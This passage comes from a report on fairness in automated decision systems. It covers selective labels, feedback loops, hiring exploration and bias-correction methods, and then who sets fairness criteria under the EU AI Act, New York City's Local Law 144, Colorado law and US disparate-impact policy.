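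Such a test cannot measure the false negative rate. The screener from the start of this report selects 160 of the 200 qualified applicants in group B, so its true false negative rate is 20%. But the company knows of only the 160 qualified applicants it selected, so the measured rate is 0%. The measured rate would still be 0% if it had selected only 10 of the 200. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the measured gap between groups is zero in this case, whatever the true gap is.

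The company could use a program to guess the missing outcomes, but Valdrighi and colleagues show that this adds its own bias. Suppose the guesses put the share of qualified people among rejected applicants 5 points too low in both groups. The company rejects 80% of group B and 50% of group A, so its estimate of the share of all applicants who are qualified is 4 points too low in group B and 2.5 points too low in group A, which widens the estimated gap between the groups by 1.5 points.

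A common alternative is to give extra weight to selected people who resemble the rejected ones. This requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is often untrue, since some defendants, for example, are not eligible for bail. Another proposal treats people as bad risks if several decision-makers would consistently reject them. This makes sense if the decision-makers judge risk well, but if they share a prejudice, the method records that prejudice as fact. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) concludes that every method of filling in missing outcomes relies on assumptions that nobody can verify.

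Reporting a range is safer. Anywhere from none to all of the 800 rejected applicants in group B could be qualified, so the false negative rate lies between 0% and 83% (800/960). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops methods for calculating such ranges. The ranges don't overstate what is known, but without further assumptions they can be too wide to use.

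### Decisions that create the next records

When a company or a police force acts on predictions, it influences which data it collects next. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing programs predict measured crime, which depends partly on how closely the police watch each group.

Suppose a northern and a southern district have equal amounts of crime, and each patrol car records 50 offences a year wherever it goes. The police start with six cars in the north and four in the south, so they record 300 offences in the north and 200 in the south. If a program then allocates cars in proportion to recorded crime, it will send six north and four south every year. Its forecast that 60% of recorded crime will occur in the north will be accurate whenever it is tested against the records.

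A more aggressive program might move one car each year to the district with more recorded crime. After four years all ten cars would be in the north, and the police would record no crime in the south.

Here the police could find the mistake by dividing recorded offences by the number of cars, which gives 50 in both districts, but this works only while the south still has a car. They could also use crimes that victims report, which depend less on patrols, though people who distrust the police may report fewer crimes.

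Lending decisions can change the borrowers as well as the records. A bank that rejects somebody denies them a chance to build a credit history, so they may look like a worse risk the next time they apply. Lending to people who can't repay also damages their credit. Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fair decisions in each round do not guarantee fairness in the long run.

### Choosing a better target or measuring outcomes again

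Changing the target worked well for Obermeyer and colleagues because the hospital already had diagnoses and laboratory results. Changing it also requires someone to notice that the old target is wrong. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used a sample of 1,024 patients to identify the problem with medical costs and help choose a better target. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adapts the idea from social science that a measure of one thing should not measure something else. Neither method can find a good target if nobody recorded one, and an employer may have nothing better than its managers' ratings.

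Isley and colleagues kept the biased scores but changed the variables. With the admissions staff, they drew up 396 criteria, such as past courses and work experience, and had a language model rate each application on them. A model trained on these ratings showed almost no bias between the male and female versions of an application. The class it admitted was also the most gender-balanced and the best, judged by the original scores.

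But the model that used ordinary embeddings was more accurate when judged by the altered scores. A real university would have only the biased scores, so an ordinary test would have led it to choose the worse model.

This remedy takes a lot of expert time and assumes that experts can list what matters. It also can't correct prejudice in how evaluators weigh legitimate criteria. Isley and colleagues altered the scores to reward applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The model still treated the male and female versions alike, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew.

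The most direct check is to measure outcomes again without the original raters. In the example, managers recorded 850 people from group B as unqualified. The company could ask 200 of them to complete a work sample and have assessors grade it without seeing names. If about 6% turned out to be qualified, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 9%, or roughly 20 to 80 misrated people among the 850. The true false negative rate of the copying screener would then lie between about 13% and 34%. This estimate is imprecise but much better than the 0% from the ordinary test.

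The company should test group A in the same way, because managers may have misrated people there too. The check works only if the work sample measures the right skills and assessors can't guess who wrote it. It also means extra work for people who may already have suffered from unfair ratings, and the company should pay them for it.

### Approving some people to learn more

When outcomes are missing because of past rejections, a company can collect them by approving some people it would normally reject. Suppose 100 applicants from group B fall just below the threshold and 30 of them are qualified. If the company hires 20 of these applicants at random, it can expect about six qualified employees and 14 unqualified ones. It learns something about people near the threshold but little about those far below it. This also harms the 14 people who fail at the job, some of whom may have left another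 one to take it.

An employer can reduce this cost by experimenting with interviews instead of jobs. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) simulated this with data from a large American company recruiting consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. A conventional model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An exploring model also gave applicants a bonus when that prediction was uncertain. If it gave two applicants a 20% chance, but the true chance could plausibly be as high as 22% for one and 30% for the other, it would interview the second and learn from the result.

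| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model did much better than the recruiters on both measures, and its hiring rate was only 5 points lower than the conventional model's. These are estimates from past applications, because the company never used either model. Li and colleagues had to infer what would have happened to applicants who were not interviewed. They assumed that the recruiters had no important information beyond the résumés, which is plausible because the recruiters did not meet applicants before choosing whom to interview.

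Hiring decisions are also human judgements. If interviewers underrate Black applicants, the exploring model will learn to predict lower hiring rates for them, however many it sends to interview. Exploration can supply missing outcomes but can't correct those that reflect prejudice. Li and colleagues found some reassurance in the job ratings and promotions of a small number of employees, though managers decide those too.

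Exploration is hardest to defend in criminal justice. Courts would endanger other people if they released high-risk defendants at random, and would jail low-risk defendants for the sake of research if they detained them at random. Researchers can instead use existing differences between judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies of bail that rely on the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

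Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers can have a program pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, then compare crime among the other 80 with crime among the 80 the strict judge released. This doesn't require detaining anyone else, but it works only if the two judges receive similar cases, and researchers can't use it to learn what would happen if defendants whom even the lenient judge detains were released.

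### Correcting the records with a model of the error

A company that cannot collect new outcomes can try to correct the ones it has. In group B, the managers recorded 150 people as qualified. If they wrongly recorded a share f of the qualified people as unqualified and made no other mistakes, the true number of qualified people is 150/(1 − f).

| Assumed share of qualified people marked down | Implied number qualified in group B |
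|---|---|
| 0% | 150 |
| 25% | 200 |
| 50% | 300 |
| 70% | 500, as many as in group A |

Once the company has chosen f, it can give the records of group B different weights in training or change how it counts errors. This takes little effort and requires nothing from applicants, but the ratings fit every row of the table equally well, so the company can't use them to check its choice of f. Isley and colleagues warn that such methods rest on strong assumptions about how the bias got into the records. Qualified people in group B are still rejected if the company assumes too small an error, while too large an error leads it to select people who may fail at the job and pass over qualified people from group A.

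### Trusting the records or assuming equality

The top and bottom rows of the table correspond to two assumptions that Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) identify in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's perseverance, from the recorded data, such as answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so a fairness method needs an assumption about how they relate to the data.

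The "what you see is what you get" assumption is that records reflect people's real qualities, apart from a small error. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a rule that treats people with similar records similarly also treats people with similar qualities similarly.

"We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so a large gap in the records comes from biased measurement. Under this assumption, giving the groups similar outcomes provably avoids discrimination.

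Friedler and colleagues argue that virtually all fairness methods rely on one of these assumptions, usually implicitly. Calibration and error rates computed from recorded outcomes depend on those outcomes being accurate. Demographic parity makes most sense if the groups are equally qualified. Applying a method under the wrong assumption hurts people. In the example, trusting the records denies 50 qualified people in group B their chance, while assuming the groups are equally qualified would deny some qualified people in group A theirs.

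Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that this disagreement also underlies the supposed conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. A company that believes its managers underrate group B could treat an employee rated 6 in group B as similar to one rated 7 in group A, and so satisfy individual fairness without assuming the ratings are accurate.

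The truth can fall between the two assumptions. Friedler and colleagues accept that biased records can exaggerate a real difference, as happens in the example. The records show a 35-point gap between the groups' shares of qualified people, of which 30 points are real and 5 come from the managers' error. A company that measured that error independently would need neither assumption.

### What data can decide

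Whether records are biased is a factual question that researchers can sometimes answer with data. Obermeyer and colleagues compared medical spending with laboratory results and found that spending was a poor guide to illness in Black patients. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that some verbal questions in the SAT, an American college entrance test, work differently for African American students, so the same score may not mean the same ability.

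Bias in recorded outcomes is harder to detect when every available measure could share it. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, reoffending was measured by new arrests, as *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* notes. If Black and white defendants reoffended equally often, the police would only have to arrest white reoffenders about 23% less often than Black reoffenders to produce ProPublica's base rates of 51% and 39%. The arrest records can't show whether that happened. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, conclude that anyone reasoning about discrimination in such a case has to make an assumption about the true rate, because it is usually impossible to measure.

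Even with all the facts, someone would still have to make a value judgement. Friedler and colleagues point out that "we're all equal" can also mean that the groups differ because of circumstances such as bad schools, and that the decision should therefore treat them as if they did not. Evidence from work samples or blind grading could not refute this view, because it is a claim about what people deserve.

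The same judgement affects what a college decides to measure. It might admit students for what they have achieved by the age of 18, or for the potential they would have shown with an equal start. A test score could measure achievement accurately but be a badly biased measure of potential. Somebody has to decide whether the records are supposed to measure achievement or potential before anyone can check them for bias.

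## Who sets the fairness criterion now

Usually the company that builds a classifier decides what counts as fair, often without noticing. A developer who tells a program to maximise clicks or correct predictions has already decided how much a gap between groups matters. Standards bodies, legislators and regulators could make that choice for companies, but so far most have only asked companies to explain it.

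### Facebook's job adverts

An employer that advertises on Facebook picks a broad audience, such as adults in one city, and Facebook's program selects who in that audience sees the advert. The campaign group Global Witness investigated job adverts that didn't target either sex. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that in France, the program showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time. If the audience was half female, a woman was about 13 times as likely as a man to see the preschool advert, and a man was about 16 times as likely as a woman to see the mechanic advert.

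In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that this way of delivering job adverts was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October. Neither body can impose fines, so the effect of their decisions depends largely on publicity and on whether anyone takes Meta, Facebook's owner, to court.

Meta rejected the French ruling, arguing that its program simply finds the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. But showing adverts to the most interested people can turn a modest difference between groups into near-total exclusion. Suppose half the audience is female, 3% of women and 1% of men would click on the preschool advert, and the program has little other information about each person. A quarter of the interested people are men, but a program that always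 picks whoever is most likely to click will show the advert only to women until it runs out of them, even if its estimates are perfectly calibrated.

The comparison with magazines is also weak because anyone can buy a sports magazine, whereas a man who never sees the preschool advert doesn't know that he missed it. Meta does have a point that more equal delivery may cost advertisers money, since they may pay to reach some people who won't apply. But the present arrangement leaves some interested men unaware of the job.

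Meta made a different choice after a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing adverts. It introduced a "Variance Reduction System", which brings the mix of people who see an advert closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Narayanan counts this among the few cases in which a company worked to fix or reduce an algorithm's discrimination, and thinks none of them would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action.

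### How a European standard acquires legal force

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data but doesn't specify how much bias is too much. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the Act in effect leaves such questions to standards bodies, whose expertise is mainly technical.

The European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their members are the national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts each standard, anyone may comment during a public enquiry, and the national bodies vote. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

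A standard that these organisations develop at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard, and it takes legal effect when its reference is published. From then on, companies that rely on the standard automatically count as compliant with the legislation it covers, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity. A provider may ignore the standard, but must then show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

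The national bodies don't always approve a draft. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft on quality management didn't get enough votes in an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. In October a standard on quality management became the first under the AI Act to appear in the Official Journal.

### What the draft on bias leaves to providers

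The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. It acknowledges that a system can't do well on every fairness metric at once. According to Napolitano, a provider would have to identify the groups at risk, starting with the traits listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It would then choose and justify a metric for each risk, and fix its tolerances before testing. The provider would record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

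For the hiring screener, the profile might list the risk that qualified applicants from group B are wrongly rejected more often, name the false negative rate as the metric and set a tolerance of 3 percentage points. Under the draft, the provider would have to use the reverse test described earlier to show that the gap is within this tolerance. In the earlier test with 200 qualified applicants from each group, the gap was 5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 11.5. An ordinary test would find no significant gap, but the screener would fail the reverse test because the true gap could easily exceed 3 points.

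This is better than choosing a metric after seeing the results, but the provider also picks the tolerance. If it had set a tolerance of 12 points in the profile instead of 3, the same data would have passed, because the whole interval lies between −12 and 12. The provider would only have had to give a reason for 12 that an authority would accept.

The draft's scope also gives companies some latitude. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Under a literal reading, a company that specified delivery to the people most likely to click could call the resulting gap intended. Discrimination law would still apply to the gap, though a court might have to confirm that.

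Testing is mandatory for the data and the program's output but only recommended for real-world outcomes. A provider that tests only the output will miss what people do with it. At Jobindex, for example, recruiters narrowed the gap in their program's recommendations.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, has said that standards tend to focus on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, warned that a company could meet every requirement and still cause harm.

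### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found 143 people who say online that they take part in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 16% came from academia and think tanks, and 9% from civil society.

The Commission cites the committee's own survey from spring 2025, which suggests the opposite. Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in that survey. But only 146 of 195 eligible participants replied, and ETUC, the trade union confederation that publishes the newsletter, cautions that the respondents may not be representative. A bare majority of the respondents would be 74 people, which is only 38% of the 195 if everyone who didn't reply worked for industry.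 The campaigners' count has a similar weakness, because it could include only people who advertise their role. A self-employed consultant might also count as a consultant in one tally and as an independent in the other.

Outsiders can't determine who sets the criterion, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members. Their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else takes part. Even the Commission's officials can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

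Headcounts may also understate the influence of large companies, because a company with branches in several countries can join several national bodies. One anonymous participant told the campaigners about experts from seven countries who all backed similar positions and turned out to have the same line manager. Another participant, who used to work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described colleagues from one company defending each other's comments across delegations. This evidence comes from a handful of interviews.

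The Commission considers industry's central role reasonable because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how the systems work, and companies must apply the result. It rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups because they would exclude AI providers. It also points to the participation of groups such as ETUC, the consumer body ANEC and the equality-body network Equinet. Some of these groups receive EU money for standards work.

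Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work but cannot vote. The Commission may reject a finished standard that conflicts with the Act, but it says it has no power to interfere with technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. This division of labour works for the flammability of toys but is much less clear for bias, because choosing between two metrics is both a technical matter and a decision about whose errors count.

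Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission in April 2026 that important issues remained, including the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and composition. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest requires disclosure of finished harmonised standards, but it took no position on documents from the drafting stage, as her letter notes (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The case record, published with the reply from the European Commission (2026), shows that she closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she still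 wanted more openness.

Some AI experts would go further and add a second track, on which the Commission itself would preside over the drafting of standards for digital laws, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

### Self-assessment, and what applicants can't see

Most providers of high-risk systems for hiring, credit, education and welfare will assess their own compliance, with no outside audit before the system goes into use. A provider can also declare that its system is not high-risk.

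Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. A rejected applicant has certain rights to an explanation of an automated decision, but no right to know in advance which metric the provider chose, what gaps it found or what tolerance it considered acceptable. An applicant who doesn't know that the tolerance was 12 points can't argue that it should have been 3. Napolitano notes that the Facebook case came to light only because a campaign group investigated, and that a dispute over credit scores from the German company SCHUFA reached the Court of Justice only because someone a lender had refused sued.

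### The case for leaving the choice to providers

No single fairness metric suits every use, from breast cancer screening to hiring. Davis and Schmidt write that standards bodies face a dilemma because vague rules give companies little guidance, while detailed ones may not fit the variety of AI systems and social values. Providers know what their programs predict and the consequences of each kind of error. Since nobody agrees on the right criterion, a legislature that imposed one would probably get it wrong for many uses, and correcting a statute takes years.

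These are good arguments for letting the provider propose the metric, but weaker ones for letting it set the tolerance. The provider has an interest in a loose tolerance, because a tight one costs it money for data and testing, while under a loose one it is applicants who lose their chance of a job. Expertise in machine learning also doesn't determine how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable. And none of these arguments requires secrecy, since a provider could keep its choice of metric and tolerance and still have to publish both.

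### New York City's audit law

New York City instead put the measure into law. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of them:

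impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The hiring screener's impact ratio for group B is 20%/50% = 0.4. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can report 0.4 and keep using the tool under this law.

Like demographic parity, the ratio does not account for who is qualified. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can hide a gap among the top scorers. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, which includes 18% of group A and 2% of group B. The published ratio would be 1, even though applicants from group A are nine times as likely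 to get an interview.

Compliance appears to be low, but it is hard to measure. For the study *Null Compliance* (2024), a team led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University had students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. A missing report may therefore mean that the employer broke the law, that it uses no such tool, or that it has concluded the law doesn't apply.

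In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced the law. The responsible city department had received two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Enforcement relies largely on complaints, and candidates who never receive a notice have little reason to complain.

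### Colorado's change of course

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. The act did not specify a fairness metric. Companies would have assessed the risks themselves, and the state's attorney general could have taken them to court.

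Companies complained that the duty was vague and expensive, and the legislature postponed it to June 2026. In a December 2025 executive order, the president singled out the law, warning that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the state was interfering with its chatbot's answers. The Justice Department joined the case and argued that the law violated equal protection. It objected in particular that the law exempts programs that aim to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and so forbids some kinds of unequal treatment while permitting others.

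Supporters of the law replied that people can't protect themselves against programs they know nothing about, and that a duty of care is an ordinary legal tool, also used in product safety. Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189 in May 2026, before any court had decided the dispute. The new law drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies instead on notice, explanations of adverse decisions, and opportunities to correct data and ask for human review. The attorney general's rules are due in January 2027.

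Colorado's first law on this question never took effect. An applicant may learn more about an individual decision under the new law than under the draft European standard, but neither sets a limit on the gap between groups. Colorado's older laws against discrimination still apply to decisions a program makes.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact used to be the main way American regulators could question a company's criterion without proving intent. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop using it as far as the law allows. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending cases that relied on it. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, described earlier, continued this policy.

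The effect depends on who else can sue. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against practices with discriminatory effects, or disparate impact, in organisations it funds, such as police departments. The Supreme Court had held in 2001 that private individuals can't enforce such rules, so the repeal leaves almost nobody to bring a case. In lending, the CFPB adopted a rule in April 2026 under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers disparate impact. Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 does cover disparate impact, but someone refused a car loan has no alternative in federal law.

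Employment has changed least, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and a president can't repeal a statute. Workers can also bring disparate impact claims under age discrimination law. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants aged 40 and over pursue such a claim collectively against Workday, which supplies hiring software. But private plaintiffs first have to find a disparity in outcomes between groups, and they lack a regulator's power to demand records.

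### Whether equalising results is itself discrimination

The administration's main reason is that disparate impact liability pushes employers to discriminate. If unequal results can make employers liable, their safest course is to equalize the results, and the direct way to do that is to take race into account.

New Haven threw out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because hardly any Black candidates would have been promoted, and it feared a lawsuit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had done well on the test then sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled in their favour because the city had acted on race without strong evidence that the test was legally indefensible. Justice Scalia wrote separately that the ban on disparate impact might conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

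Defenders point to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact under Title VII. The company required a high school diploma for better-paid jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than white ones. White employees who had taken those jobs before the requirement existed did them well without diplomas. Proving what the managers intended would have been hard, but the requirement was useless as well as harmful. The law doesn't demand equal results, because an employer can keep a test that the job requires.

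The strength of the objection depends on how a company closes the gap. If it lowers the threshold for group B alone, two applicants with the same score can get different answers because of their group, and it is fair to call that unequal treatment. If it replaces university reputation with a work sample, it applies one rule to all applicants, and the qualified people it used to miss benefit whatever their group. Scalia's reasoning still applies in part to the second case, because the racial gap prompted the company to look for a new rule. But if companies were barred from looking for new rules for that reason, they would have to keep variables like Duke Power's diploma requirement. The objection is therefore a good reason to restrict some remedies, but not to stop measuring gaps.

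### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Narayanan thinks much of this effort makes a category error by treating fairness as a property of the classifier. In Narayanan's view, fairness can be a property of a whole decision system, which includes the organisation, its staff, the people it judges and the society around them. The classifier is one component, and its statistics can't show whether the whole system is fair.

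Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit, or to a score that a defendant can't challenge. In hiring, vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview program gave the same applicant a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Employers use such tools mostly for low-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres, so most of the people who have to perform for a machine have little money. A fairness metric can't detect this pattern because it measures one program at a time.

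Narayanan concludes that many harms have causes that fairness metrics don't address. The institution may be broken, or people may have no way to appeal. In other cases the dispute is political. In 2016 Amazon used cost and efficiency to choose which neighbourhoods got free same-day delivery, and in the cities concerned white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in an eligible neighbourhood. Almost any gap here could be justified by some definition of fairness. Narayanan thinks democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections, should settle how far Amazon should make up for a history of segregation. A criterion that most people reject will meet fierce resistance, however well philosophers defend it.

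Local Law 144 supports the complaint about audits, since it requires employers to publish selection rates but not to show that the tool works. The Facebook case fits the complaint less well, because the program itself selects who sees a job advert, with no recruiter in between, so its output is almost the same as the outcome for people. The hospital software that predicted medical costs is another counterexample, because changing its prediction target removed most of the disparity and nobody had to reform the hospital first. Narayanan accepts that a few cases can be fixed this way.

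"Category error" is therefore too strong a term. A classifier can make a decision system unfair even though it can't make one fair, just as faulty brakes make a car unsafe but working brakes aren't enough to make it safe. In an earlier book, Narayanan and his co-authors wrote that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics and should never serve as constraints. These cases don't contradict that more modest position, which still counts against any rule that treats passing a test as proof of fairness.

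Leaving the dispute to politics has problems too. Colorado's legislature met the resistance that Narayanan predicts and backed down before its law took effect, leaving companies to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Public opinion may also fail to protect small groups. Laws against discrimination exist partly because majorities have tolerated it, and Narayanan notes that redistribution is unpopular in the United States.

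Politicians also need the statistics that Narayanan thinks receive too much attention. A legislature choosing between a tolerance of 3 points and one of 12 for the hiring screener would want to know that the looser tolerance allows up to 18 more of the 200 qualified applicants in group B to be wrongly rejected.

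## Giving affected people a say in the criterion

Companies, standards committees and legislatures rarely ask the people affected by a classifier how it should treat them. Wong argues in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that those people should help choose the fairness criterion. Amsterdam tried a weak version of that idea when it built a program to screen welfare applications. The city consulted a council of welfare recipients but continued the project after the council told it to stop.

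### Why Wong thinks the choice is political

Wong criticises the "technical view", on which the meaning of fairness is already settled and engineers only have to build it into the program. There is no agreed definition. Researchers keep proposing new ones (a talk that Wong cites counted 21), and philosophers have long disagreed about fairness too. These disagreements are about ends, so a better algorithm can't settle them. The criteria also conflict mathematically, so whichever one a developer adopts, somebody can use another to call the result unfair. Making a program fairer can also make it less accurate, and then the developer has to weigh fairness against the program's purpose, such as public safety in bail decisions.

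Each criterion also favours somebody's interests. A judge wants the high-risk label to be right for most of the people who get it, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to be no more likely than anyone else to get it wrongly. Wong adds that it is wrong to impose a serious risk on people without their consent unless something justifies it, and that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. The choice of criterion is therefore political. Because reasonable people will keep disagreeing about it, Wong looks for a procedure that even the losers can accept as fair.

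The appeal to accuracy is the weakest step in Wong's argument. More data or a better target can sometimes both narrow a gap between groups and improve predictions, so there is less to dispute than Wong implies. Conflicting criteria also don't prove that values conflict if, as Hedden argues, fairness requires few of those criteria. But somebody still has to decide who bears the remaining errors, which is enough to support Wong's conclusion.

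### Four conditions for a fair procedure

Wong borrows the procedure from Norman Daniels and James Sabin, who designed it for health insurers and public authorities deciding which treatments to pay for. They too must choose between reasonable claims that they can't all satisfy. Adapted to algorithms, the procedure has four conditions:

- **Publicity.** Decision-makers publish the criterion and their reasons for it. Wong adds that they must explain in plain language who gains and who loses, and that the choice is illegitimate if they fail to.
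- **Relevance.** They rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and include a broad range of those affected in the discussion.
- **Revision and appeals.** People can challenge the decision, and decision-makers can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- **Regulation.** Public authorities make sure that decision-makers, including private companies, meet the other three conditions.

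Critics find the relevance condition vague because it doesn't define "fair-minded". Wong turns to a stricter version by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, which Wong reads as favouring the option most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. Suppose 900 honest applicants belong to group A and 100 to group B. One program would wrongly flag 5% of group A and 20% of group B, or 65 people. Another would wrongly flag 8% of both groups, or 80 people. If everyone voted for the program that gave them the lower risk, the first would win by nine to one. Badano's condition favours the second, because the highest risk anyone faces is 8% instead of 20%. The 15 additional wrong flags matter, but on this view overall efficiency can't override the claims of the people who are worst off.

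Wong also rejects simple votes. In one experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues let online workers vote on which facts about a person a program could fairly use. Wong objects that this only adds up preferences, so nobody has to give reasons, answer objections, or learn from the people a program harms.

### Experts, courts and elected legislatures

Most people may not be able to work out what a criterion would do to them. Equal precision, for example, sounds fair to almost anyone who hasn't seen how many innocent people it can leave under suspicion. That is a good reason for experts to calculate and explain the consequences, as Wong's publicity condition requires, but it doesn't show that they should also decide whose errors matter more.

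Elected legislatures have a better claim to decide the criterion than an unelected panel of volunteers, because every citizen can vote for legislators and later remove them. Wong also leaves open who counts as affected. A fraud check on welfare applications affects the applicants most, but it affects taxpayers too. Wong argues against relying on existing statutes, saying that legislation changes slowly and that algorithms can discriminate by patterns no statute lists. Those are reasons to let affected people choose within limits that a legislature sets, but not to let a panel overrule the legislature.

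Courts are the best protection against a majority that picks a criterion unfair to a minority, because judges don't need the majority's votes. But courts have to wait for somebody to sue. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She won in court, but Dutch policy still gave investigators wide powers over other people on welfare. Courts can also apply only existing law, which seldom specifies a fairness measure.

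### Inferring a criterion from people's choices

Researchers can ask people in a survey which fairness criterion they prefer, but many people have never thought about the question. Researchers can instead show them pairs of programs and infer a criterion from their choices. Suppose two programs each predict whether ten people in group A and ten in group B will reoffend, and six people in group A and two in group B later do.

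| | Program X | Program Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in group A | 5, of whom 4 reoffend | 4, of whom 4 reoffend |
| Flagged in group B | 3, of whom 1 reoffends | 4, of whom 1 reoffends |
| Total errors, including missed reoffenders | 6 | 6 |

Someone who finds program Y less discriminatory probably favours demographic parity, since Y flags four people in each group. Someone who prefers program X may care about false positive rates, which are 25% in both groups, or about accuracy, since X makes three errors in each group. The researcher can then show that person a new pair of programs to find out which of the two they care about.

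Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) used this method in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*. They asked online workers which of two algorithms was more discriminatory, in up to 20 comparisons about predicting either reoffending or skin cancer. Demographic parity best matched most people's choices in both settings. This may be partly because it takes the least effort to check, since people only have to count the flags in each group. But effort probably isn't the only reason, because the result held when the researchers explained the other criteria and made them easier to evaluate.

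Other experiments produced different results. For *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues had 502 online workers compare two programs for bail decisions. Each program equalized one property across racial groups and left another unequal. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but in every trade-off a sizeable minority strongly preferred the less popular option. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Saxena, Huang and colleagues asked people how to divide money between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. Most favoured dividing it in proportion to those rates, which is closer to rewarding merit than to demographic parity.

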